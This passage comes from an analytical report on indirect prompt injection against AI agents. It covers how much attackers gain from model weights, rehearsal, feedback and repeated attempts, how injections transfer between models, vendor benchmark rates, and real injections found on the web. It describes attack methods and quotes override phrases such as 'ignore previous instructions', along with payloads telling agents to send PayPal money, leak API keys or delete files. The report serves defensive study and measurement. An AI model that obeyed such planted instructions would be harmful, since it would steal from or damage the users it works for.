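Of the things an attacker may not know, the user's exact request is usually the easiest to work around. A website's purpose suggests what type of task users will bring to it, so an attacker who will accept any victim can write an injection for that type of task and wait for a suitable request. An attacker who wants to rob a particular person can't rely on this, because that person may never make such a request. Suppliers, customers and colleagues are better placed because they know which decisions their documents will inform.

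Attackers still face a real barrier when the injection must contain a fact they can neither look up nor guess. SOPBench gave its attackers such a fact by telling them what private information the user's previous task had involved. Choi and colleagues tested how much another such fact matters by giving the items on a page random identifiers. Injections with a wrong identifier never worked on any of the six models, while those with the right one succeeded in 60 to 100% of cases.

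Developers can easily create this barrier with random identifiers. The paper's example of an identifier from Atlas ends in eight hexadecimal characters, which allow 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, values. But random identifiers only stop attacks that have to match one. In Choi and colleagues' tests of a GPT-5.2 agent on AgentDojo's tasks, agent data injection succeeded in 49.1% of cases without an added defence and in 28.7% after they attached random tags to the names of data fields. Many of the attacks that still succeeded added an invented entry to a list, such as a false transaction, which the agent counted in a total even though the entry's tag was wrong.

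## Can the attacker rehearse on the same model?

Anyone who can look up how a coding agent formats comments can usually pay to use the agent too. The stranger on the issue page could copy the public project into a private account, post the hostile comment there, ask the agent to fix the issue and watch what it does. If the attack fails, nobody notices, and the stranger can keep rewording the comment until it works before posting it on the real page.

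How much rehearsal helps depends on how much of the model's internals the stranger can inspect, what they learn from each failed attempt, and whether the maintainer's agent behaves like the stranger's copy.

### Weights, probabilities and text

White-box and black-box access are the two ends of a range. With white-box access, the attacker can compute gradients, which estimate how small changes to the input would change the output. An attacker in between lacks the weights but sees both the output text and the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens.

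The difference matters when an injection fails. Suppose the attacker wants the model to write the tokens t_1 … t_T. In *Claudini* (2026), a study of white-box attacks, the loss of an injection x is

L(x) = −Σ log p(t_i | C(x), t_1 … t_{i−1})

where C(x) is the whole context with the injection in it and the sum runs over all T tokens. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to write the wanted text, and it grows as that text becomes less likely. An attacker with the weights can compute both the loss and its gradient. With probabilities alone, the attacker can still compare the losses of two failed injections and keep the better one. With text alone, the two failures may look the same even if one came close.

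Anyone can download open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma, so an attacker can have full access to them. The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini don't release the weights, and outsiders can usually only send text and read the reply. Some hosted models also return probabilities. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) read these from GPT-4o-mini, which they used to judge injections.

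Getting feedback on an attack is a separate capability. An attacker may learn only whether the attack worked, for example by whether a stolen file arrives. They may also see the agent's actions, such as the pages it opened and the tools it called, or even the reasoning that led it to refuse. After posting a comment on the real issue page, the stranger sees at most the agent's public reply, but in a rehearsal the stranger is also the user and sees whatever the product shows its users.

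### Gradients against queries

Hofer and colleagues compared an attack that uses the model's weights with one that only queries the model. They took five user tasks and four attacker goals from each of AgentDojo's four settings (office work, banking, travel and team chat), which gives 80 task-goal pairs. The targets were GPT-5 and two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B.

The white-box method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the attacker's demand unchanged and adds 15 tokens on each side of it. At each of 800 steps, it uses gradients to propose 256 changes to those tokens, computes the loss for each and keeps the best. The resulting tokens are mostly gibberish. The method aims for a sentence in which the agent agrees to the demand, because this worked better than aiming for the exact code of a tool call.

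The query method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), produces readable text. GPT-5 writes several injections, and GPT-5-mini scores the target agent's response to each from 1 to 10. TAP keeps the highest-scoring injections, up to eight, and GPT-5 uses the agent's replies and tool calls to write variations on them. This repeats for up to five rounds.

The researchers ran every search four times and tried each finished injection six times. An attack counted only if it changed the test environment as the attacker wanted.

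| Method and target | Injection built for one known task | Injection built for any task |
|---|---|---|
| GCG on Qwen3-4B | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP on Qwen3-4B | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| GCG on GPT-5, using injections built on open models | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| TAP on GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |

TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours per search for a known task, compared with 1.5 for GCG. For injections meant to work on any task, TAP took 2.4 hours and GCG took 21.9. Hofer and colleagues couldn't run TAP on Gemma3-4B because they had no suitable way to give that model tools. According to figures that Chen and colleagues reproduce, GCG succeeded against Gemma3-4B in 20.2% of runs, compared with 6.7% for the bare demand.

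How much an attacker loses by not knowing the user's request depends on the model, although the last column seems to show no loss. Against Qwen3-4B, TAP's task-universal injections worked almost as well on travel tasks, which the search had never used, as on the others. Against GPT-5, they never worked on travel tasks.

Task-universal injections also depended on using GPT-5 to write them. When GPT-5-mini was used instead, their success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% on GPT-5. The success rate of injections written for a known task fell much less, from 44.6% to 36.6% on Qwen3-4B and from 4.5% to 2.8% on GPT-5. An attacker who can't guess the user's request therefore needs a stronger model to write the injections, and in 2026 anyone can pay for access to one.

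### Why did the attacker with the weights do worse?

Having the weights can't make an attacker weaker, since anyone who has them can also run TAP. The result is specific to GCG, and Hofer and colleagues attribute it to GCG's unstable optimization under a reasonable compute budget.

Their best evidence comes from replacing GCG's gradient-based proposals with random ones and changing nothing else. On the office and chat tasks, the random version succeeded in about 33% of runs and the original in about 25%. A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, but swapping one token for another is a large change, so the prediction is often wrong. The random version still selected candidates by their loss, which requires probabilities but not gradients. So for this method, an attacker who could see the probabilities would do about as well as one who had the weights.

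GCG also optimizes for slightly the wrong result. An agent can write that it will send the email and then call the wrong tool or use the wrong address. Chen and colleagues make this point about methods borrowed from jailbreaking, where the attacker mostly needs the model to agree.

TAP and GCG also differed in more than access to the weights. TAP could use GPT-5 to rewrite the whole injection, including the pretext, while GCG could only change the padding around a fixed demand. To measure how much access to the weights helps, researchers would have to give both attackers the same model for writing injections and give only one of them the target model's weights.

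Better algorithms make attacks that use a model's weights much more effective. *Claudini* gave coding agents more than 30 published attack methods and had them repeatedly write and test new ones without human help. The best new method succeeded in every test against the hardened model Meta-SecAlign-70B, while the best earlier method reached 82% even after tuning. The agents had developed the new method on three smaller, unrelated models, but it still needed Meta-SecAlign-70B's weights to produce an injection for that model.

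The tests were also easier than hijacking an agent, because the model only had to print the word "Hacked" while following written instructions. Nobody has shown that the new methods work as well when the model must call the right tool with the right details. On some of AgentDojo's hardest tasks, Chen and colleagues' black-box method succeeded against the same model in 21.9% of cases, compared with 0 to 3.1% for six handwritten templates.

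An attacker with the weights can also study why an injection works. *IterInject* compared attacks on Qwen3.5-27B and found that, in layers 31 to 47, successful injections drew more of the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token counts. Blocking attention to the injection in those layers reversed 9 of 28 successful attacks, while blocking it in a set of earlier layers reversed 4. Revising an injection by watching only the agent's behaviour also increased attention in those later layers, so an attacker can partly exploit this weakness without the weights. An attacker with the weights could revise injections specifically to increase that attention, though *IterInject* didn't test whether this would work better than revising from behaviour alone.

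An attacker who has downloaded a model can also rehearse on it as often as their hardware allows, with no provider to watch for abuse or close their account.

### Do injections carry over to other models?

An attacker who can't get the victim's weights can build an injection on a downloaded model and hope it also works on the victim's model. Hofer and colleagues tested this with GCG, using 20 task pairs and only injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B.

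| Target | Injection built for one known task | Injection built for any task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the source | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The injections kept about half their effectiveness within the Qwen family, even on a model almost 60 times the size, but lost nearly all of it outside that family. A different company's training seems to be a bigger obstacle than a difference in size.

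Hofer and colleagues conclude that attacks built on small open models don't transfer to models like GPT-5, but they tested this only with GCG's gibberish. They didn't test GPT-5 with the readable injections that TAP had found for Qwen3-4B. Those would probably have done badly too, because many of them posed as orders from an authority, and GPT-5 tended to ignore such orders. The few injections that succeeded against GPT-5 looked like normal content, such as payment details in a bill.

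The best evidence on readable injections comes from a public contest run by Gray Swan with several AI companies and two government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, in 41 scenarios involving tools, code or a computer screen. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation up to the injection, knew exactly which action they had to cause and saw how the agent responded. The researchers call these conditions more permissive than typical real ones. In most scenarios, participants also had to make the agent's final answer hide what it had done.

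They then ran each of 2,679 successful injections on every model that could handle its scenario. The results depended heavily on which model the injection had originally succeeded against.

| Model the injections had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not a transfer | 44 to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1 to 5% | Over 10% |
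| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25 to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Injections that worked on the most resistant model usually worked on the others, but those that worked on a weak open model failed against the strongest. An attacker therefore gains little by practising on a weak model if the victim uses a strong hosted one. If the victim's model is weak or unknown, the strongest hosted model is a reasonable substitute to practise on.

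An injection often failed when rerun, even on its original model. For the Claude and GPT families, at least half of the reruns succeeded. The injections built for Opus therefore did about as well on other companies' models as contest injections did on their original models.

The 44 to 81% is probably somewhat too high. It rests on only 44 injections, and in the main rounds of the contest participants beat Opus in just 13 of 37 scenarios, which were presumably among the easier ones for every model. Participants could also reuse on one model what had worked on another, which makes the models look more alike. Still, variants of a single template, in which the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation, together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. That would be hard to explain if the models shared no weaknesses.

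Automatically generated injections transfer less predictably between models. Chen and colleagues built theirs on GPT-5-nano and tried them on other small hosted models. In a test with one attacker goal and 16 banking tasks, the injections succeeded in 45.0% of runs on GPT-4o-mini but only 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a second test, with eight pairs of tasks and goals from all four of AgentDojo's settings, they succeeded in 48.3% of runs on GPT-4o-mini and 55.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, Gemini completed the user's own task in only 6.7% of runs in the second test, so many victims would have noticed that something was wrong.

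All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Whether injections transfer between today's strongest models is an open question.

### How much is feedback worth?

When nearly every try fails, a bare pass or fail gives a search very little to go on. Chen and colleagues filled the gap with a second opinion. Their method trains a small language model to write injections, and GPT-4o-mini compares each new one with the best so far and estimates the chance that it is closer to working. The small model learns from the total reward

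R = α·r_sec + β·r_util + γ·r_pref

where r_sec shows whether the attacker's goal was achieved, r_util shows whether the agent also finished the user's task, r_pref is the judge's estimate, and the Greek letters are weights that set how much each part counts.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the method succeeded in 36.6% of cases against GPT-5-nano with the judge and 25.0% without it. Against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, the judge raised the rate only from 95.1% to 97.7%. The judge has no access to the victim's internals, so an attacker can buy one from another company as a useful substitute for feedback from the victim.

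These results still depend on the assumption that the attacker knows whether the user's task succeeded. Chen and colleagues say this is realistic when the attacker controls the rehearsal or a developer is testing its own product, but that an attacker can't observe the outcome in a live attack.

In *IterInject*, a program uses the agent's visible behaviour to classify the attack as successful, partly successful, detected or ignored. It adds a short description, such as which steps the agent completed, and a language model then rewrites the injection. The table gives success rates on InjecAgent, a set of tests for agents with tools, using Qwen3.5-27B. The ready-made disguises in the table came from strategies used in the Gray Swan contest.

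| What the attacker uses | Harmful action | Stealing data and sending it out |
|---|---|---|
| The bare demand | 0% | 6.3% |
| Revision after feedback | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| A ready-made disguise | 24.2% | 18.8% |
| A disguise and revision | 66.7% | 34.4% |
| A disguise, revision and the record of all earlier tries | 69.2% | 60.2% |

Revision nearly tripled a decent injection's success at causing a harmful action but did little for a poor one. The record of earlier tries helped most with theft, which takes several steps, probably because the attacker could see which steps had already worked. On average, the full method needed fewer than three revisions. The experiment didn't test an attacker who learned only pass or fail, so it can't separate the benefit of knowing which of the four outcomes occurred from the benefit of trying again.

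The gains were smaller on the more realistic AgentDojo tasks. The benchmark's fixed injections succeeded 32.9% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 11.6% on GLM-5.1. The full method raised these rates to 47.8% and 17.5%, while a rival search that makes generic changes to its injections reached 39.2% and 18.2%.

*IterInject* also reports a test on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Revised injections achieved five of nine goals, while the bare demand achieved only one. The agent was running MiniMax-M2.1 instead of Claude and approved its own permission requests, so the test is weak evidence about the product most people use.

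This attacker can watch the agent but doesn't know the user's request, which is an odd combination. An attacker who posts on an issue page wouldn't see which files the agent opened in a live attack, and would know the request in a rehearsal, having written it. The method also scores each injection on the same case used to revise it, so its results don't show how well the finished injection would work against another user.

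The companies that build the agents can get the most detailed feedback. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to find injections against its own browser agent. Before settling on an injection, this attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which predicts how the agent would respond and returns its full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and repeats the process several times. In one attack it found, the user asked the agent only for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive.

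OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, and says this gives its own attacker an advantage over them. That is plausible, since the reasoning could reveal whether the agent overlooked an injection, distrusted it or got stuck. But OpenAI gives no success rates for attacks with or without access to the reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how large the advantage is.

### How close is a private copy?

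A rehearsal can also mislead an attacker who has the right model, because an agent has other components besides its model. How closely an outsider can reproduce the victim's agent depends on how it is built.

| The victim's agent | Closest copy an outsider can get | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model in open-source software | The same model and software | The user's settings, data and added instructions |
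| Product on general sale | The same product on the attacker's own account | The user's settings, data and saved memory |
| A company's own agent, built on a hosted model | The same model, rented directly | The hidden instructions, tools and filters |
| A company's own agent, built on a private model | A different model | The model and everything around it |

The hidden instructions in a product on general sale are less of an obstacle than they seem, because the attacker can test injections on a copy that has the same instructions. An injection that works on that copy has overcome them, even if the attacker has never read them.

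*MUZZLE* assumes that the attacker can run the agent locally and record the messages that pass between the agent and the model. The search then cuts the recording at the point where the injection appears, tries different wordings there and sends each version straight to the model, which takes much less computation than running the whole agent again. The attacker posts only the finished injection on the real site, using an ordinary user account. The paper argues that this applies to proprietary agents too, because their messages also cross the network. That seems right for an agent that runs on the user's own computer. When an agent runs on its maker's servers, the messages presumably stay inside the maker's network. The experiments used two open-source agents, so they don't show whether the method works on proprietary ones.

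The same model can respond differently depending on whether the route to it includes a filter. Chen and colleagues reached Claude 3.5 Sonnet through a reseller that had added Amazon's filter for harmful content, and their method succeeded in only 12.6% of cases. They think the filter probably explains part of the low rate. An attacker who rehearsed through that route might discard injections that would work on an unfiltered agent. Rehearsing without the filter would lead an attacker to overestimate the chance of success against a filtered agent.

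The model's settings also matter, though perhaps less. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the contest's injections on Kimi K2, the injections succeeded in 35% of cases with step-by-step thinking switched off and 30% with it on.

Updates are harder to rehearse for. In December 2025, OpenAI retrained Atlas's model against the attacks it had found and gave the new version to every user. In the contest, the same collection of injections succeeded in 45% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This gives a rough idea of how much difference a new version can make, but it doesn't directly measure how quickly a rehearsed attack stops working, because most of those injections had originally beaten other models.

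A model update reaches the attacker's copy too, so someone who emails a victim can rehearse the injection and send it the same day. A stranger who puts an injection in an issue comment has to wait until the maintainer hands the issue to an agent. If that takes three months, the agent may run on a model that didn't exist when the stranger rehearsed, so the stranger would have to keep testing and editing the comment.

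## How many attempts does the attacker get?

Researchers count several different things as attempts. The stranger makes one each time they reword the comment and run the private copy again, and each time they post another comment for the maintainer's agent to read. If a hundred people's agents read the same comment, that counts as a hundred attempts.

| What the attacker repeats | Cost of each repeat | What ends it |
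|---|---|---|
| Private rehearsal | One run of the attacker's own copy of the agent | The attacker's budget, or a provider that notices the abuse and closes the account |
| Tries on one victim | Often another email or comment, which the victim may see | A suspicious victim, a spam filter, or a ban on the attacker's account |
| One injection read by many victims' agents | Nothing, once it is posted | Removal of the content, or an update to the agent |

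Attackers can repeat an attack most easily in rehearsal. Participants in Abdelnabi and colleagues' email contest averaged about 550 submissions each. An office worker who kept receiving strange emails from one sender would probably report them long before the 550th.

An attacker doesn't always need new text to try again on the same victim. A language model's output varies from run to run, so a comment that fails once may work later. If the maintainer runs the agent on the same issue every day for a week, the attacker gets seven tries from a single comment. But any failure can also be the last try, because the agent may mention the odd comment in its report and the maintainer may delete it.

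### The chance of at least one success

If every try on a victim succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 5%, ten tries give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Suppose an injection has a 5% chance of succeeding against an agent on each attempt, independent of earlier attempts. An attacker who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Suppose a second agent always obeys the injection in 5% of situations and never does in the other 95%. A single attempt in a randomly chosen situation also succeeds 5% of the time, but repeating it in the same situation gives the same result, so ten attempts still have only a 5% chance of success. A developer who published only the single-attempt rate would report 5% for both agents, even though an attacker who tries ten times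 is about eight times as likely to succeed against the first.

An injection's chance of success can vary with the agent's situation. If situation i has success probability p_i, and repeats within a situation are independent, the overall success rate after k tries is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all situations. This rate is at least p, the average single-attempt success rate, and at most 1 − (1 − p)^k. The upper limit holds for an attacker who repeats the same injection. An attacker who improves the injection after each failure can exceed it, because the success probability rises from one try to the next.

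The formula can be far off, as results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. Very strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attempts | Measured rate for Claude Opus 4.5 | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
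| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts and badly for a hundred. All three measurements fit a simple mixture in which 37% of situations are completely safe from these attacks and each attempt in the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. The success rates would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't prove that a safe 37% exists, but it shows why an attacker might gain almost nothing by going from 100 attempts to 1,000 without changing the attack.

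Detection also limits the number of tries. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, fails and gets the attacker caught with probability d, and otherwise lets the attacker try again. With no other limit, the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

P(success before being caught) = p / (p + d)

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding (p) and a 20% chance of failing and being noticed, which ends the series (d, a value invented for illustration). The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is then 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%, and the series lasts four attempts on average. Warning the user after a failed attack can therefore protect them even if it doesn't make the model more resistant.

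### The US government's tests of January 2025

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), includes an early comparison of single and repeated attacks. The tests used AgentDojo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The five attacker goals ranged from sending a harmless email to copying the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom.

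On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded in 57% of cases on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, almost all would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries, so some attacks must have been much harder than others. Single-attempt results also varied widely by goal. Making the agent download and run a malicious program worked often, while stealing large amounts of data worked less often.

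Better attacks made a larger difference in the same study. Testers from the US institute and its British counterpart wrote new attacks for this model using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office setting, then tried them on other tasks there. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings. The two increases had different starting points, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that an attacker who can rehearse may need only one try on the victim.

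CAISI recommended counting repeated attempts when an attacker can make them at little cost. Its numbers are now out of date because the model tested dates from October 2024.

### What developers publish now

Anthropic and OpenAI both report Gray Swan benchmark results as the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives OpenAI's.

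| Model | Who reported it | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | OpenAI | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different rates, so the two companies probably used different selections of attacks or different settings. The table therefore can't show how much more resistant Opus 5 is than Astra. In each company's figures, the newer model did much better than the one before.

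Anthropic reports single-attempt attack success rates of 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. If attempts were independent, these rates would rise to about 3% and 7% after 15 attempts, somewhat above the measured 2.0% and 5.5%. Rounding could explain part of the gap for Opus 5.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported there, but more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

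For its version of the benchmark, OpenAI used 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's public contests in early 2026, covering coding, tool use and computer use. If those contests had the same rules as the one Dziemian and colleagues describe, the people who wrote the attacks had more access than most real attackers. But they wrote the attacks before Astra was tested on them, so 15 attempts from this fixed collection are less dangerous than 15 by someone who studies each failure and revises the injection.

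OpenAI's own test measures success per query. An automated attacker called GPT-Red tries to redirect the agent through outside content, and OpenAI reports the share of queries in which the model resisted. That share rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra was only about threefold. The difference in units may explain part of the gap, but OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, and a model may improve more against the kind of attacker it trained with than against others.

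### Do safeguards hold up against many attempts?

Developers often add safeguards around a model, such as a filter that scans what the agent reads for injections. Anthropic has published several results with and without these safeguards.

| Model and setting | What the rate counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser | Individual attacks | 8.0% | 1.4% |
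| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Single attempts | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The safeguards removed most of the successes in the first two rows but only about a quarter in the last row, whose figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The models and settings differ, but the number of attempts alone could produce this pattern. If attempts were independent, cutting the single-attempt success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% would reduce an attacker's chance of success in 100 attempts from almost 100% to about 76%. A safeguard that stops five attacks in six is therefore very useful against a single attempt but much less useful against a hundred. To stop a persistent attacker, it has to block some attacks every time or alert someone who can prevent further attempts.

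In its browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment but measured the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments where at least one did. The attacker succeeded in 1.4% of attacks, which could mean one or two successes in every environment or dozens in a few. A company worried about persistent attackers would need to know in how many environments the attacker succeeded at least once.

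Success rates also depend on the attacker Anthropic chose. Attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding setting failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker built with a Gray Swan tool succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in coding tests. The newer model may have been easier to hijack, but it more likely faced a harder test. A rate of zero after 200 attempts is therefore weak evidence about what a better attacker could do with the same number.

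The same caution applies to Opus 5 in a browser, where no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that agents meet, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

### One injection and many victims

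An attacker who will accept any victim can post one injection and wait. If agents read it N times and each encounter has a chance p of success, the expected number of successes is

expected successes = N × p

At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, 100,000 encounters would produce 200 successful attacks. Most injections on the web are presumably weaker than ones picked from a contest, so the average one would probably succeed less often. An injection that someone had refined in advance until it worked on Opus 5 could succeed far more often.

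Unlike the formula for repeated tries, this one doesn't require independence, but dependence does affect how the harm is spread. In an extreme case where each injection reached 100,000 users' agents, one injection in 500 would hijack all of them and the other 499 would hijack none. The average success rate would still be 0.2%, and the expected number of victims per injection would still be 200. Users of the same product run the same model with the same hidden instructions, so their results are likely to be correlated to some extent.

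Removing the content limits N. Suppose 50 agents a day read the stranger's comment and a moderator deletes it after four days. That gives 200 encounters and, at a success rate of 0.2% per encounter, an expected 0.4 successes. If the comment stays up for a month, the expected number is 3. A hijacked agent might also draw attention to the comment, so a successful attack may be removed sooner than one that fails unnoticed.

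### Choosing the right number

A published rate that is useful for one question about an agent can be misleading for another. The table shows this with Opus 5's results on Gray Swan's attacks.

| Question | Suitable number | Result for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the agent meets one injection by chance? | Single-attempt rate | 0.2% |
| Can a determined attacker hijack one particular person's agent? | Rate within the number of tries the attacker could make | 2.0% for 15 tries |
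| How many of a product's users will attackers harm? | Encounters multiplied by the single-attempt rate | 200 per 100,000 encounters |

All three assume that the agent reads the injection. For the second question, a company also has to decide how many tries an attacker could plausibly get, which depends on who would see the failures. The stranger on the issue page might post a handful of comments before the maintainer blocks the account. Someone attacking a customer-service agent could send hundreds of messages from different addresses over several months, and the failures may go unnoticed if no employee reads that inbox. Fifteen attempts is probably more than the stranger would get and too few for testing the customer-service agent. That test should be closer to the 200 attempts that Anthropic used for Opus 4.6.

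## What access have real attackers had?

People have been putting injections on the public web since at least October 2024. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* has the best count. It searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". Of the 27,860 matches, 15,785 were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The other 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages, or about 1 page in 124,000.

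The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan servers across the internet, which brought the total to 15,387. They searched both services specifically for pages with injections, so only the Common Crawl figures give any indication of how common injections are. The table shows who placed the injections found in Common Crawl.

| Who placed the injection | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
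|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone supplying content, such as a job advert | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user posting a comment or similar | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

The percentages understate the importance of users, because an operator can add the same text to every page of a site by changing one setting, while a commenter has to post each injection separately. Users posted 1.8% of the injections, but those injections appeared on 81 of the 285 hosts (28%). Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, where users write nearly everything.

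Operators can also write in places commenters can't. More than half of their injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of the page and a browser doesn't display. Across all three sources, 87% of injections were invisible to human visitors. Some were in headers or in comments in the page's code, and others were in text too small or too pale to see. A site that limits outsiders to ordinary posts gives them few ways to hide text.

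### Why site operators plant injections

Many operators are trying to keep bots away. The table gives the aims of all 15,387 injections, some of which have more than one.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
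| Override the instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The study classifies disruption as offensive and the next two aims as defensive, but the same people often seem responsible for both. The injections come from 2,042 hosts in total, so at least 1,617 must have both disruptive and protective ones. The most common text, with 3,504 copies, tells the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. One version adds that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Its author was presumably annoyed with companies that copy websites for training data and not trying to steal from people whose agents visit the site.

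Other operators want to spot automated applicants, so their job adverts tell AI systems to begin any application with a particular phrase. An operator's instruction can also protect the agent's user. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article from Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, quotes many real injections and opens with a note telling AI agents to treat them as educational and not to follow them.

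Defensive injections can still harm innocent users, who may get random numbers instead of a summary. In its own search of Common Crawl for *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google found a site operator who tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A few sites include commands to delete files or databases. An agent with command-line access could do serious damage by obeying one, even if its author meant it as a joke.

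### The few with criminal aims

Google searched several monthly editions of the archive for phrases typical of prompt injection, had its Gemini model classify the matches, and reviewed the results by hand. It found a small number of attempts to steal data and some to destroy it. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

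Google reports that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no absolute counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* gives a more alarming account of similar material. The security firm Forcepoint published the article in April 2026, and its author, Sewani, works there. One of the ten injections is an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another is meant to direct donations to a payment link. Others are meant to obtain an API key (a password that programs use), delete files or send visitors to the attacker's site. Nine of the ten are in places a visitor wouldn't see, such as code comments and hidden paragraphs, which suggests that most of the attackers controlled the page.

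Several of the injections look more like jokes or tests than crimes. One is an instruction to write a poem about corn, another is to insert the word "cows" into summaries, and a third is labelled "AI funnies". The instruction to provide an API key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise. Sewani calls the PayPal injection a weapon ready for use because it specifies the link, the amount and the steps. Those details show that its author had thought about what an agent would need, but the article doesn't describe any agent that paid.

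Sewani also takes repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organized tools, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found no evidence of coordination. In that study, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections. However, some templates had hundreds of copies on a single host, and people can copy a well-known phrase without working together.

The clearest case of a motivated attacker is a scam page that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page sells "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. It also contains 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the page. The seller hid some of the attempts, encoded others, repeated the demand in several languages and used a script to assemble more text after the page loaded.

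This attacker had more power than the stranger on the issue page. They owned the page under review, knew that the reviewer's task was to approve or reject it, and could make sure the reviewer read it by submitting the advertisement. They probably had no feedback on which injections worked, since otherwise they would have had little reason to include 24. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has fooled a deployed ad reviewer.

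### Injections that a deployed agent read

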